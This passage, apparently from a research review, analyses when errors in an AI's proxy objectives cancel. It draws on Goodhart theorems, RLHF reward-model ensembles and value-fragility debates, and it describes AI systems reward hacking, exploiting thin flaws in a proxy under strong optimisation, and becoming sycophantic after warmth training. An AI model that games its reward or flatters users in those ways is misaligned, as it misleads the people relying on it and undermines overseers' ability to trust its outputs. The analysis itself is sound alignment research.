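This hope combines the claim that the errors cancel in the total with the claim that every goal survives. Suppose people want one unit each of health and friendship, and an AI delivers two units of health and no friendship. If every unit is worth the same, the total is exactly right even though the goal of friendship is completely unmet.

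Whether either claim holds depends on four things: how independent the errors are, how hard the optimiser searches, whether further progress on a goal becomes less valuable, and whether success on one goal can make up for failure on another. The calculations below are illustrations, not results from the literature, except where a source is named.

### Independent errors

Suppose a proxy estimates how well any plan serves each of 100 equally important goals, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation (a typical size) of 1. If the errors are independent, the overestimates largely offset the underestimates, and the average error across the 100 goals has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$.

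If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average over $n$ goals is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors about 100 goals are equally large and have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of their average is 0.46 times that of a single error, about what five independent goals would give. Even a million goals would reduce it only to 0.45. Correlations like this arise easily. If a designer measures every goal with surveys, for example, a plan that makes people answer more cheerfully will look better on all of them. Averaging over more goals doesn't reduce a bias common to all of them.

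Even if the errors are completely independent, they tend to cancel only in the total. If the 100 errors follow a bell curve, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.5 standard deviations. The proxy can therefore be nearly right about a plan as a whole and badly wrong about its effect on one goal.

### Weak selection

The figure of 0.1 applies to a plan that someone picks without looking at its score. An optimiser picks the plan with the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. The table assumes that all plans are equally good and that the 100 errors in each plan are independent.

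| Number of plans the optimiser compares | Average error in the winning plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

The best of a million plans lies about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. The errors roughly cancel in most of these plans, but the optimiser picks one in which they don't. With a correlation of 0.2 between goals, the error in the winning plan would be about 2.2.

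People can still benefit despite this. Suppose the plans also differ in real quality, by the same typical amount of 0.1. The highest-scoring of a million plans then scores about 0.69 above the average, and about half of that is real, so people are still better off than with a plan chosen at random. Whether this remains true under much stronger optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur.

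### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when selecting for a high proxy score stops helping. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error.

The answer depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve:

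$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the bell curve. Suppose an optimiser accepts only options that score above some threshold, and the threshold keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues prove two results for errors that are independent of true utility:

- If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true utility has no upper limit, the average true utility of the accepted options rises without limit.
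- If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense) and the tail of true utility is sufficiently lighter, the average true utility of the accepted options falls back to that of an option chosen at random.

An option can score 10 by combining a true utility of 5 with an error of 5, or by having ordinary utility and an error of 10. If utility and error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, two values above 5 are about ten billion times as likely as one value above 10. High scorers therefore tend to be good options that the proxy also overrates. But if utility still follows that bell curve and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, an error above 10 happens once in 100 options, whereas a true utility above 5 together with an error above 5 happens once in about 87 million, so almost every high scorer is an ordinary option with a huge error.

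Errors may not cancel even if they are light-tailed and average zero. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true utility is between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of true utility. Yet only about one option in a billion has a true utility above 6, while about one in a thousand is a mediocre option that scores above 6 because of error. Kwa and colleagues state that the true utility of the accepted options tends to 0 as the threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre options need a slightly smaller error to pass, but in either case raising the threshold soon stops helping.

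The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ is the weight of this penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the model close to behaviour that the reward model can judge.

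If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average reward with almost no penalty. Suppose the original model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. A new policy might behave almost exactly as before but, once in 100,000 answers, give one that earns over a million. This adds at least 10 to the average reward but raises the KL divergence to only about 0.00015. With a light tail, where the probability is $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would raise the KL divergence to about 10.

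Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the reward is heavy-tailed. They also prove that when true utility is light-tailed, the policies with a vanishing penalty end up no more useful than the original model. They don't prove that training finds such policies, and think it more likely that both the reward and the penalty would grow, perhaps along with true utility. Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails, though they doubt that real errors are independent.

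Capping the reward would rule out this failure but can create another. An AI that trades shares makes rare, enormous gains and losses that really matter, and capping its reward would teach it to ignore them.

### When maximising the proxy is the best bet

Errors can cancel in expectation even when they don't cancel in any particular case. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) argues this by writing the true goal as $U = V + W$, where $V$ is now the proxy and $W$ is an unknown correction. If every possible correction is exactly as likely as its opposite, the corrections average zero, and an agent with no other information does best by maximising the proxy.

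He then argues that people usually know more than this. Suppose the proxy counts straight pieces of metal and the true goal is to make nails. An AI that takes over the world's metal production to maximise the proxy would do terribly at making nails. The opposite correction would make the true goal twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody wants that, so the two corrections are not equally likely.

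Anyone who fears Goodhart's law believes that full optimisation of the proxy is worse than some default policy. If $\pi_0$ now stands for the default and $\pi_V$ for the policy that maximises the proxy, that belief implies

$$W(\pi_0) - W(\pi_V) > V(\pi_V) - V(\pi_0) \geq 0$$

so the proxy overrates its own favourite policy by more than that policy's apparent advantage. An agent that knows this should no longer simply maximise the proxy. But as a commenter objected, the inequality concerns only one policy, and the agent may find another that exploits the proxy in a different way. Armstrong replied that nobody can get much work out of a single bit of information.

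Another commenter showed that the general warning is little help to an agent deciding when to stop optimising a proxy. If the proxy covers one good and omits another that competes for the same resources, the right stopping point depends on whether there are spare resources and which good matters more. The agent should keep optimising indefinitely if resources are unlimited, but shouldn't optimise the proxy at all if the omitted good is more valuable and all the resources are already in use.

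Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, goes further and argues that ignoring a goal can be the best policy even for people who have that goal. A robot stands between two squares. It thinks there is a 50.1% chance that people want it on the left square and a 49.9% chance that they want it on the right, and it can't find out more. The best policy is to go left and stay there. Over ten turns, this has an expected value of 5.01, compared with 4.50 for spending five turns on the left, one crossing and four on the right. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would also accept the rule of staying on the likelier square if they didn't know in advance which one the robot would think likelier, because a robot that divides its time between the squares loses some of it crossing.

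The errors cancel here only across possible cases. In the actual case, one goal gets ten turns and the other gets none, so this argument supports the claim about the total but not the claim about each goal. Some people might value the 4.50 more than the 5.01 because it guarantees at least four good turns.

Armstrong doesn't conclude that proxies are safe. People's true goal may be missing from the AI's list of possibilities, or the AI may consider it unlikely because it is complicated. Some candidate goals may also be much easier to score highly on, so an AI that maximises the average would focus on those. Putting all the goals on a common scale would reduce that problem. Rohin Shah added that the argument assumes the AI can't learn more about what people want. If it can, it should usually do so before committing to a proxy.

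The reasoning also depends on the agent's probabilities being good. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong's earlier posts, points out that Bayesian methods aren't always *calibrated*, so events they give a 70% chance don't necessarily happen 70% of the time. An agent can't expect its own estimates to be wrong in a predictable direction, but its starting assumptions may still be wrong.

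### Diminishing returns

The robot ignores the right square because its tenth turn on the left is worth as much as its first. With most goals, later gains are worth less than earlier ones. Suppose an AI divides one unit of money between goals A and B, and each goal is worth the square root of the share it gets. The best division is half each. The table shows what happens if the AI has the wrong weights or the wrong kind of proxy.

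| Proxy | Share for A and B | Value of A | Value of B | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square roots, weights 1 and 1 | 50%, 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.414 | 0 |
| Square roots, weights 1.1 and 0.9 | 60%, 40% | 0.77 | 0.63 | 1.407 | 0.5% |
| Square roots, weights 1.5 and 0.5 | 90%, 10% | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.265 | 11% |
| Linear in money, weights 1.1 and 0.9 | 100%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 29% |
| Omits B | 100%, 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 29% |

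If the proxy includes the diminishing returns, errors of 10% in the weights reduce the total by only 0.5%, because moving a little money away from the best division helps one goal almost exactly as much as it hurts the other. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so errors of 20% reduce the total by 1.9%. Neither goal is abandoned, although B ends up about 10% lower than it should be.

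With the linear proxy, the same errors in the weights do as much damage as leaving B out. Each unit of money always scores higher when spent on A, so the AI has no reason to stop spending on A. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows the danger of omitting goals, but a proxy that includes every goal can still drive one of them to its minimum.

The proxy can be linear if the limits the AI faces are curved. Suppose A and B can take any values whose squares add up to at most 1. A proxy of 1.1A + 0.9B then also loses only 0.5%. Armstrong describes this with the *Pareto boundary*, the set of outcomes where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. Small errors in the weights change the compromise only slightly if the boundary is rounded, but they can send the AI to either end of the boundary if it is flat.

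Armstrong also gives his robot an extra square, worth 0.7 to the left goal and 0.5 to the right. Its expected value is 0.60 per turn, compared with 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes there and both goals are partly met. But if an option gave the left goal 1.5 and the right goal −0.1, the robot would prefer it and harm the right goal. A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter worried that scarce resources would make such conflicts common. Armstrong replied that scarcity often leaves room for mutual gains, as in most of the economy, and that the worst conflicts are between opposed values, such as creating flourishing lives and minimising suffering above all else.

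Very mild diminishing returns do little in practice to protect a goal that the robot considers unlikely. Armstrong states, without proof, that if the reward for another turn on a square falls to $1/(\log n + 1)$ after $n$ turns there, the robot will visit both squares infinitely often, whatever probabilities it gives them. He doesn't say how soon it would switch squares, but if it were 99% confident in the left-hand square, its reward there would have to fall 99-fold before the right-hand square became attractive. That would take more than $10^{42}$ turns, so in practice the robot would never visit the right-hand square.

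Diminishing returns can help even when nobody knows exactly which goals matter. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong imagines an AI with a budget of 1,000 to divide among 1,005 variables. People care about five known variables and about 100 of the others, but the AI has no information about which 100. If its proxy contains only the known variables, it spends 200 on each and raises each to about 14. If the proxy also includes the others, weighted by their 10% chance of mattering, the AI spends some of the budget on them too.

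Judging by Armstrong's figures, each variable seems to reach the square root of the money spent on it. If so, the expected total across the 105 variables rises from 71 to 122. Each known variable falls to about 8 and each unknown one reaches about 0.8, so every goal is at least partly achieved.

The AI still needs a list that includes people's goals, and it needs to know whether more of each is good or bad. Armstrong acknowledges both problems. A commenter also doubted that any system could do the calculation with as many variables as the real world has.

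### Goals that can't replace each other

In the cases so far, a gain in one goal could make up for a loss in another, but no gain can make up for a loss in an essential goal. Armstrong's example is a universe with twice as much friendship but no fun, which most people would not consider as good as one with both.

Suppose the value of the outcome in the money example is the lower of A and B instead of their sum. The same 10% errors in the weights reduce the value by 10% instead of 0.5%, because the extra spending on A is wasted. If the AI omits B, the value falls to zero.

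Having many goals also stops being an advantage when all of them are essential. Suppose there are 100 goals, and an AI has an independent 1% chance of destroying each. If the values of the goals add up, the expected loss is 1% of the total, and adding more goals tends to bring the actual loss closer to 1%. If every goal is essential, the chance that they all survive is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and each added goal lowers it further.

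An AI that knew some goals were essential could allow for this. In a second version of the 1,005-variable example, the proxy is the lowest level among the variables people care about. Some of the unknown variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much money to reach the same level. With only a few stiff variables, the AI mostly neglects them, which works only if nobody cares about them. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about at least one is more than 98%, so the AI spends money on them all. This is cautious, but it leaves every variable much lower than the known ones were before.

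Treating everything as essential can therefore be wasteful. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong (2021) divides variables into those people can trade against each other, those that are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous if they fall too low. He argues that designers must be careful about which variables they include and which category each belongs in, but can be careless about the exact weights, because a wrong weight usually has a limited effect. If a proxy treats a necessary variable as tradeable, the AI may sacrifice it for gains elsewhere.

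If one necessary variable has already failed, an AI that considers only the worst variable would give up almost any amount of tradeable value for a tiny chance of repairing it. Armstrong therefore prefers a weighted average of possible utility functions, with large penalties where they are justified. A commenter replied that this doesn't work against an opponent. Someone who must cross a minefield without knowing how the enemy chose where to put the mines has good reason to plan for the worst arrangement.

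### Nearly perfect proxies that fail

A designer might hope to avoid these problems by making the proxy very accurate. Cross and colleagues study how accurate it would have to be if the AI's power could grow without limit. They define an *optimiser* as anything that turns a target function, a starting probability for each state of the world and an amount of power into new probabilities, subject to these rules:

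- With no power, the probabilities stay the same.
- More power never lowers the target's expected value.
- As power grows without limit, the probabilities concentrate on states that score as close to the maximum as one likes, and the target's expected value approaches that maximum.

One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{kg(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here $k$ is the optimiser's power and $g(x)$ is the value the AI gives to state $x$.

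A proxy is *$\eta$-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting point, the expected value to people ends at $\eta$ or below as power grows. It is *catastrophic* if people end up with the worst value available. This definition is demanding, so a proxy can fail to meet it and still do great harm with some optimisers.

In their railway example, an AI controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight, and if both turn, they crash. The AI agrees with people about everything except the crash. The last three columns show what a Boltzmann optimiser would do if all four arrangements were equally likely at first.

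| Arrangement | Value to people | Value to the AI | Probability at power 0 | At power 10 | At power 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% | Almost 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 25% | 70% | 99.3% |

The expected value to people falls from 0.5 to 0.26 and then to 0.006. The proxy is exactly right about three of the four states, but under strong optimisation only the fourth matters.

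For a world with finitely many states, Cross and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of states that the AI and people value differently. If people consider no state perfect (a value of 1) and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows even one mistake. Such a proxy gives the worst state a value of 1 and every other state the value people give it, so an AI optimising the proxy would choose the worst state. A railway with 20 switches has over a million arrangements, so designers would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

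If some states are perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. Otherwise, an optimiser could settle on a perfect state that the AI also rates at 1. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect and people distinguish at least three levels of value, no proxy with an error rate below 10.1% is catastrophic.

In a continuous world, no degree of accuracy short of perfection is enough. Cross and colleagues let the state be a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and require the AI's values to be within some tolerance of people's almost everywhere. They prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions. The construction has three steps:

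1. Start with people's own values and trim off the extremes, by less than the tolerance allows.
2. At a state that people consider the worst possible, add a spike that rises to 1.
3. At some other state, add a spike that falls to 0, so that the function still uses the whole scale.

Both spikes can be arbitrarily thin. In a one-dimensional world, suppose each covers 0.0001 of the range. Designers who tested the proxy at 1,000 random points would have an 82% chance of missing both. A strong enough optimiser would still reach the top of the upward spike, because that is the highest point.

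Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit how hard a system optimises, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks from the best-scoring fraction of the available actions. If a quantilizer chose at random from the top 10% of states in this example, its chance of landing on the upward spike would be at most 0.1%.

### All the right goals, traded off wrongly

Their last result concerns *tradeoff proxies*, which include every goal but may weigh the goals differently than people do. Both people's utility and the proxy must rise whenever any goal improves and the others stay the same. Theorem 6.1 states that if the feasible outcomes are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto boundary gives people a utility of $\eta$ or less.

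One direction of the proof is simple. A tradeoff proxy never scores an outcome above another that is better for some goal and no worse for the rest, so its maximum lies on the boundary. If the proxy is $\eta$-catastrophic, then some boundary point is worth $\eta$ or less. For the other direction, Cross and colleagues show how to build a proxy whose maximum is at any boundary point one chooses.

Consider an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients raise satisfaction but leave money for fewer meals. Some proxy for this tradeoff will lead the AI to serve as many meals as possible with no customer satisfaction, even though it values satisfaction.

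Let meals $m$ and satisfaction $s$ each run from 0 to 1, with $m^2 + s^2 \leq 1$, and suppose people value $m + s$. The best outcome is worth 1.41. Optimising the proxy $1.1m + 0.9s$ loses only 0.5% of that value, as before. But optimising $m + s^3/2$ leads to $m = 1$ and $s = 0$, which is worth only 1. This proxy always rises with satisfaction, but the first small improvements raise it so little that the AI never makes them.

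The theorem also limits the damage. In this example, every point on the boundary is worth at least 1, so no tradeoff proxy can make people more than 29% worse off in the limit. If satisfaction were close to essential, the same corner would be worth almost nothing, and the theorem would barely limit the loss. Even then, the worst possible outcome would be to serve no meals and satisfy nobody. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if the set of feasible outcomes is unusual, in that there is an outcome on the boundary that doesn't beat any other outcome in every respect.

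### Why bad proxies need not be likely

These theorems show that certain tests can't exclude every bad proxy, but not how often training would produce one. In the restaurant theorem, $1.1m + 0.9s$ and $m + s^3/2$ both count as tradeoff proxies, although a designer who asked for both goals might be far more likely to get something like the first. Cross and colleagues call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies under a strict test to be well aligned.

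Estimating the danger requires a probability for each possible proxy. Suppose the railway AI misjudges one randomly chosen arrangement, giving it a random value between 0 and 1. The arrangement people like best still ranks first 75% of the time, and the crash ranks first only 2.5% of the time.

A low chance of error in each state is less reassuring when there are more states. If there were a million harmful states, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of outscoring every acceptable one, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%. Errors that tend to occur together are harder to average out, but they would lower this chance because they would be concentrated in fewer proxies.

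Cross and colleagues consider assuming that training is more likely to produce simple functions, and there is some evidence for this. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and changing that language can make the probability of any particular proxy as large or as small as one likes. A useful estimate would need a stronger assumption about which functions a real training process is likely to produce.

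## How likely are such errors to cancel in practice?

Nobody has measured how often the errors in an AI's goals cancel. People disagree mostly about what kind of errors remain after training and whether anyone will be able to correct them. Experiments now provide evidence on parts of these questions, but they use small or older models.

### Small mistakes and missing pieces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a well-known case for pessimism in his essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that human value has more than one dimension, and that an AI missing one of them could make the whole future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the central line, "A single blow and all value shatters", along with Yudkowsky's qualification that only some blows do this. An AI that understood everything except the importance of contact with reality might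 put people into machines that feed them pleasant illusions. One that left out consciousness might build a thriving civilisation in which nobody experiences anything. Yudkowsky also claimed that as someone altered an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith cites, replied that these examples all involve a very specific kind of mistake, which is leaving something out completely. Someone describing a face in writing might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on thousands of photographs won't leave them out. Its model of a face is slightly inaccurate, and most of the faces it produces still look like faces. Grace expects an AI that learns what human flourishing looks like from many examples to make similarly mild errors. If so, its errors are more like the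 slightly wrong weights in the last section, which left people 0.5% worse off, than the omitted goal, which left them 29% worse off.

The comparison works for producing typical faces, but searching for the image that the system rates most face-like is a different task. *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that Marklund and colleagues cite, reported images that people couldn't recognise but that networks classified with high confidence. A reader of Grace's argument made the same objection about morality, expecting any maximiser to find and exploit bugs in its model of what people value. So Grace may be right about the errors but wrong about the outcome, if the AI searches hard enough for places where its model fails.

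### What value fragility needs in order to hold

Yudkowsky's examples don't establish that *every* small difference in goals is ruinous. The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is a version of Goodhart's law called *extremal Goodhart*. A proxy may track people's real goals among familiar options, but a strong optimiser searches a much larger space, where the two may be unrelated. If they are, you should expect the option with the highest proxy score to be about as valuable as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter has very little value to anyone.

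Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the connection fails. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues on light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors are part of that explanation.

The argument also depends on an agent that optimises to the extreme, and Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone produces one. The usual picture of a paperclip maximiser also assumes, among other things, that the AI always values extra resources as much as the first ones and cares only about outcomes, not how it achieves them. An AI that could get 99% of everything it wants from a modest amount of resources, and would need whole galaxies for the last 1%, would have much less reason to take what people are using. The last 1% could still tempt it if taking over were easy and safe. The paperclip example also exaggerates the difference between the AI's goals and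 ours. An AI with slightly odd ideas about being helpful, harmless and honest would behave much like one with the right ideas until something pushed it far from ordinary situations.

If the argument applied to any difference in values, it would also apply to differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best possible experience, or a life inside an illusion machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy all value. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser if they were in charge, which suggests that value can survive some differences. But agreement in everyday cases isn't much evidence that value would survive in extreme ones. He quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then one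 goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

### Do people's mistakes cancel because people are weak?

In an online debate about how closely an AI must match human values, one participant suggested that flawed people do limited harm because they are bad at achieving their goals. On this view, many of their actions cancel out, leaving a small net gain or loss.

Suppose someone with a slightly mistaken aim takes 100 steps, each with a 55% chance of going towards that aim and a 45% chance of going the other way. On average, they end up 10 steps closer to it. An agent that always steps towards the aim ends up 100 steps closer, so the same mistake has ten times the effect. The participant's real examples were rulers with the power to carry out their plans, including Stalin, who collectivised farms, and Tokugawa Iemitsu, who closed Japan.

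The other participant asked whether making a friend ten times more stupid would do good if making them ten times cleverer would do harm. It would be a strange coincidence if people already had the best possible level of intelligence. Greater intelligence should also help an agent foresee the harm its plans would do.

This objection is correct that strength amplifies good aims as well as bad ones, but whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how quickly the harm grows. Suppose an agent heads 10 degrees away from the direction people want. Each step's length of progress in the wanted direction is worth 1, and the harm is the square of the distance the agent has strayed to the side. The net value is about 8 after 16 steps, which is close to its maximum, then falls to about zero after 33 steps and −26 after 50. A weak agent that stops after 16 steps therefore leaves people better off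 than a stronger one that continues. If the harm were equal to the sideways distance instead of its square, going further would always help.

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about limiting capability guarantees that, however little information a designer can supply about people's preferences, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing about those preferences. It assumes only that some policies chosen without such information may turn out better than others. But most proxies might have no such limit, so the theorem doesn't settle how strong an agent should be either.

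### Can other AIs and institutions correct the mistakes?

Grace pointed out that the world is already full of agents whose goals don't match those of humanity, such as corporations and political movements, and that laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in line. An AI that didn't suddenly take over would be one more such agent, and people could keep modifying it. The result would depend on whether its influence grew faster than people could correct it. She called this an empirical question and had seen little analysis of it.

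Whether error keeps accumulating depends on whether the damage is reversible, as a simple model shows. Suppose AI systems add one unit of error to the world each month, while institutions undo 20% of the existing error. The error levels off at 5 units. If the AI systems start adding 2 units a month, it levels off at 10, unless institutions also double their rate of correction. If the AI systems add only one unit a month but a tenth of it can never be undone, the reversible part levels off at 4.5 units, while the irreversible part reaches 12 after ten years and keeps growing.

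Several AIs might also correct one another if they make different mistakes. If each of ten AIs independently neglects a random half of people's goals, the chance that all ten neglect a particular goal is about one in a thousand. If they all neglect the same half, adding more AIs of the same kind doesn't help. Real systems seem to lie between these two cases. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites recent studies that found correlated failures across large families of language models.

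Even independent AIs might not help a person whose goals none of them shares. Carlsmith argues that small differences in values might grow under strong optimisation, even between people. If so, a world divided among many powerful agents could still be poor by everyone else's standards. In his illustration, one agent fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and another with drawing pins. He considers whether rivals would stop each agent from reaching such extremes, but says he has trouble finding a convincing example.

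### Errors that all point the same way

Paul Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) gives a reason to expect the same goals to lose out each time. AI systems become good at whatever their developers can measure and reward, so they advance easily measured goals more than others. A school, for example, gets test scores every term, but it may take decades to find out whether its pupils stayed curious. A stronger AI would widen this gap if its extra ability went mainly into raising test scores.

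Errors like these can average out to zero and still do damage. Suppose ten goals each deserve 10% of society's effort, but five measurable goals get 18% each and five hard-to-measure goals get 2% each. The average error in the shares is zero. If each goal is worth the square root of its share, total value falls by about 11%, and each hard-to-measure goal loses more than half its value. Random errors of the same size would leave different goals short of effort in different years, giving each a chance to recover, but this bias affects the same five every year.

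Yudkowsky makes a related argument, which Carlsmith also quotes, about why mistaken goals persist. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, which leads it to correct the belief. No similar process corrects a goal that matches what people want in the situations its trainers test but differs elsewhere. People can object to the differences they notice, but not to the ones they miss.

Better measurement would reduce the bias Christiano describes, and AI could help provide it by judging things that used to require an expert's time. That would solve the problem only if the AI judges didn't share a bias of their own.

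### Does averaging reward models remove the errors?

The reward models used in RLHF allow a fairly direct test of whether errors cancel. Developers can train several, average their scores and see whether an AI still finds answers that score well without being good, which is known as *reward hacking*.

Early results were mixed. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued that ensembles, or groups of reward models, help. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles outperformed single reward models but didn't eliminate reward hacking. Ensembles whose members had different random starting points in pretraining, the long first stage of training, did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. Some kinds of reward hacking survived in both because every member made similar errors.

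Afrin and Shihab explain the pattern by splitting each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks only the second part. In their audit of real reward models, four judges reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. The earlier formula for correlated errors then gives an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, averaging more judges, however many, would reduce the variance no more than 1.8 independent judges would.

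Developers also can't detect the shared part of the judges' errors by checking whether the judges agree. Suppose an answer deserves a 5. Three judges who give it 2, 5 and 8 disagree sharply, but their average is exactly right. If all three give it 8, they agree perfectly and are all wrong by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal a shared error, because three accurate judges would also give three 8s to an answer that deserved an 8, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality.

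Evidence on whether such errors cancel can be hard to get. In one comparison, the rankings of two outside judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. Without an answer key, it may be impossible to tell how large the shared error is.

Search makes whatever error remains more important. If an AI writes $K$ answers and submits the one with the highest average score, the expected overestimate is at most

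$$\sqrt{2v \ln K}$$

where $v$ describes the spread of the averaged error, and any constant bias towards the prompt as a whole is left aside. This limit assumes light-tailed errors. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises it by about 41%. Four judges worth 1.5 independent ones lower it by only 18%.

Afrin and Shihab then tested all 31 possible combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models chose one. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems. The best single reward model, which the researchers had picked using other problems, chose a correct answer 7.5% of the time, and the average of all five did so 10% of the time. Across all combinations, five reward models beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from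 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average.

Averaging the judges' scores reduced how much they overrated their chosen answer, but it closed only about a tenth of the gap between the typical single judge and a perfect one in finding good answers. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so these results might be quite different for a more capable model. The judges' errors also concerned only one goal, correctness. With many goals, a bias towards long or confident answers could affect the scores for all of them at once.

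### When training for one trait lowers another

Developers also train models for particular traits, and improving one trait can unintentionally damage another. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested this with five language models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained each model on the results. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions that have definite answers.

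| Test or situation | Rise in error rate after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |
| All tests, user expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| All tests, user states a false belief | 11.0 |
| All tests, user states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

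Error rates on the plain questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so even the smaller increases are substantial.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Warm models also gave shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Asking a model to be warm, without extra training, also increased errors, but less and not as consistently.

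The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They seem to have kept the ability to give accurate answers while using it less. The realised value of accuracy therefore fell, but accuracy probably remained attainable. The success of the cold training also suggests that it did.

All four tests measure some form of accuracy, so the consistent losses are evidence of one tradeoff rather than of four goals failing together. Still, the mistakes did not average out across topics or models, and they were largest when a user was sad or mistaken, which is when an accurate answer may matter most. The final version of the study, which *Nature* published in April 2026, has the more cautious title *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing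 with users when they are wrong.

The tradeoff may depend partly on the training examples. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to trick into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. Cheung and Yang asked whether the weakness came from empathy itself or from how the training data was built. They rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable, paired them with warm, calming replies, and report an improvement across three experiments on four models. If such results hold up, developers could keep more of both traits, but they would first have to notice which one they were losing.

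### How much would a designer have to tell the AI?

Experiments on today's models can't settle what happens under extreme optimisation. Marklund and colleagues approach that question by asking how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. Their Theorem 1 is easiest to follow in the simplified case they use to explain it. Each outcome is either safe, with probability $p$, or unsafe. A fully capable agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy score among those it can bring about. For the agent to end up somewhere safe with probability $v$, where $v$ is above $p$, the proxy must contain at least

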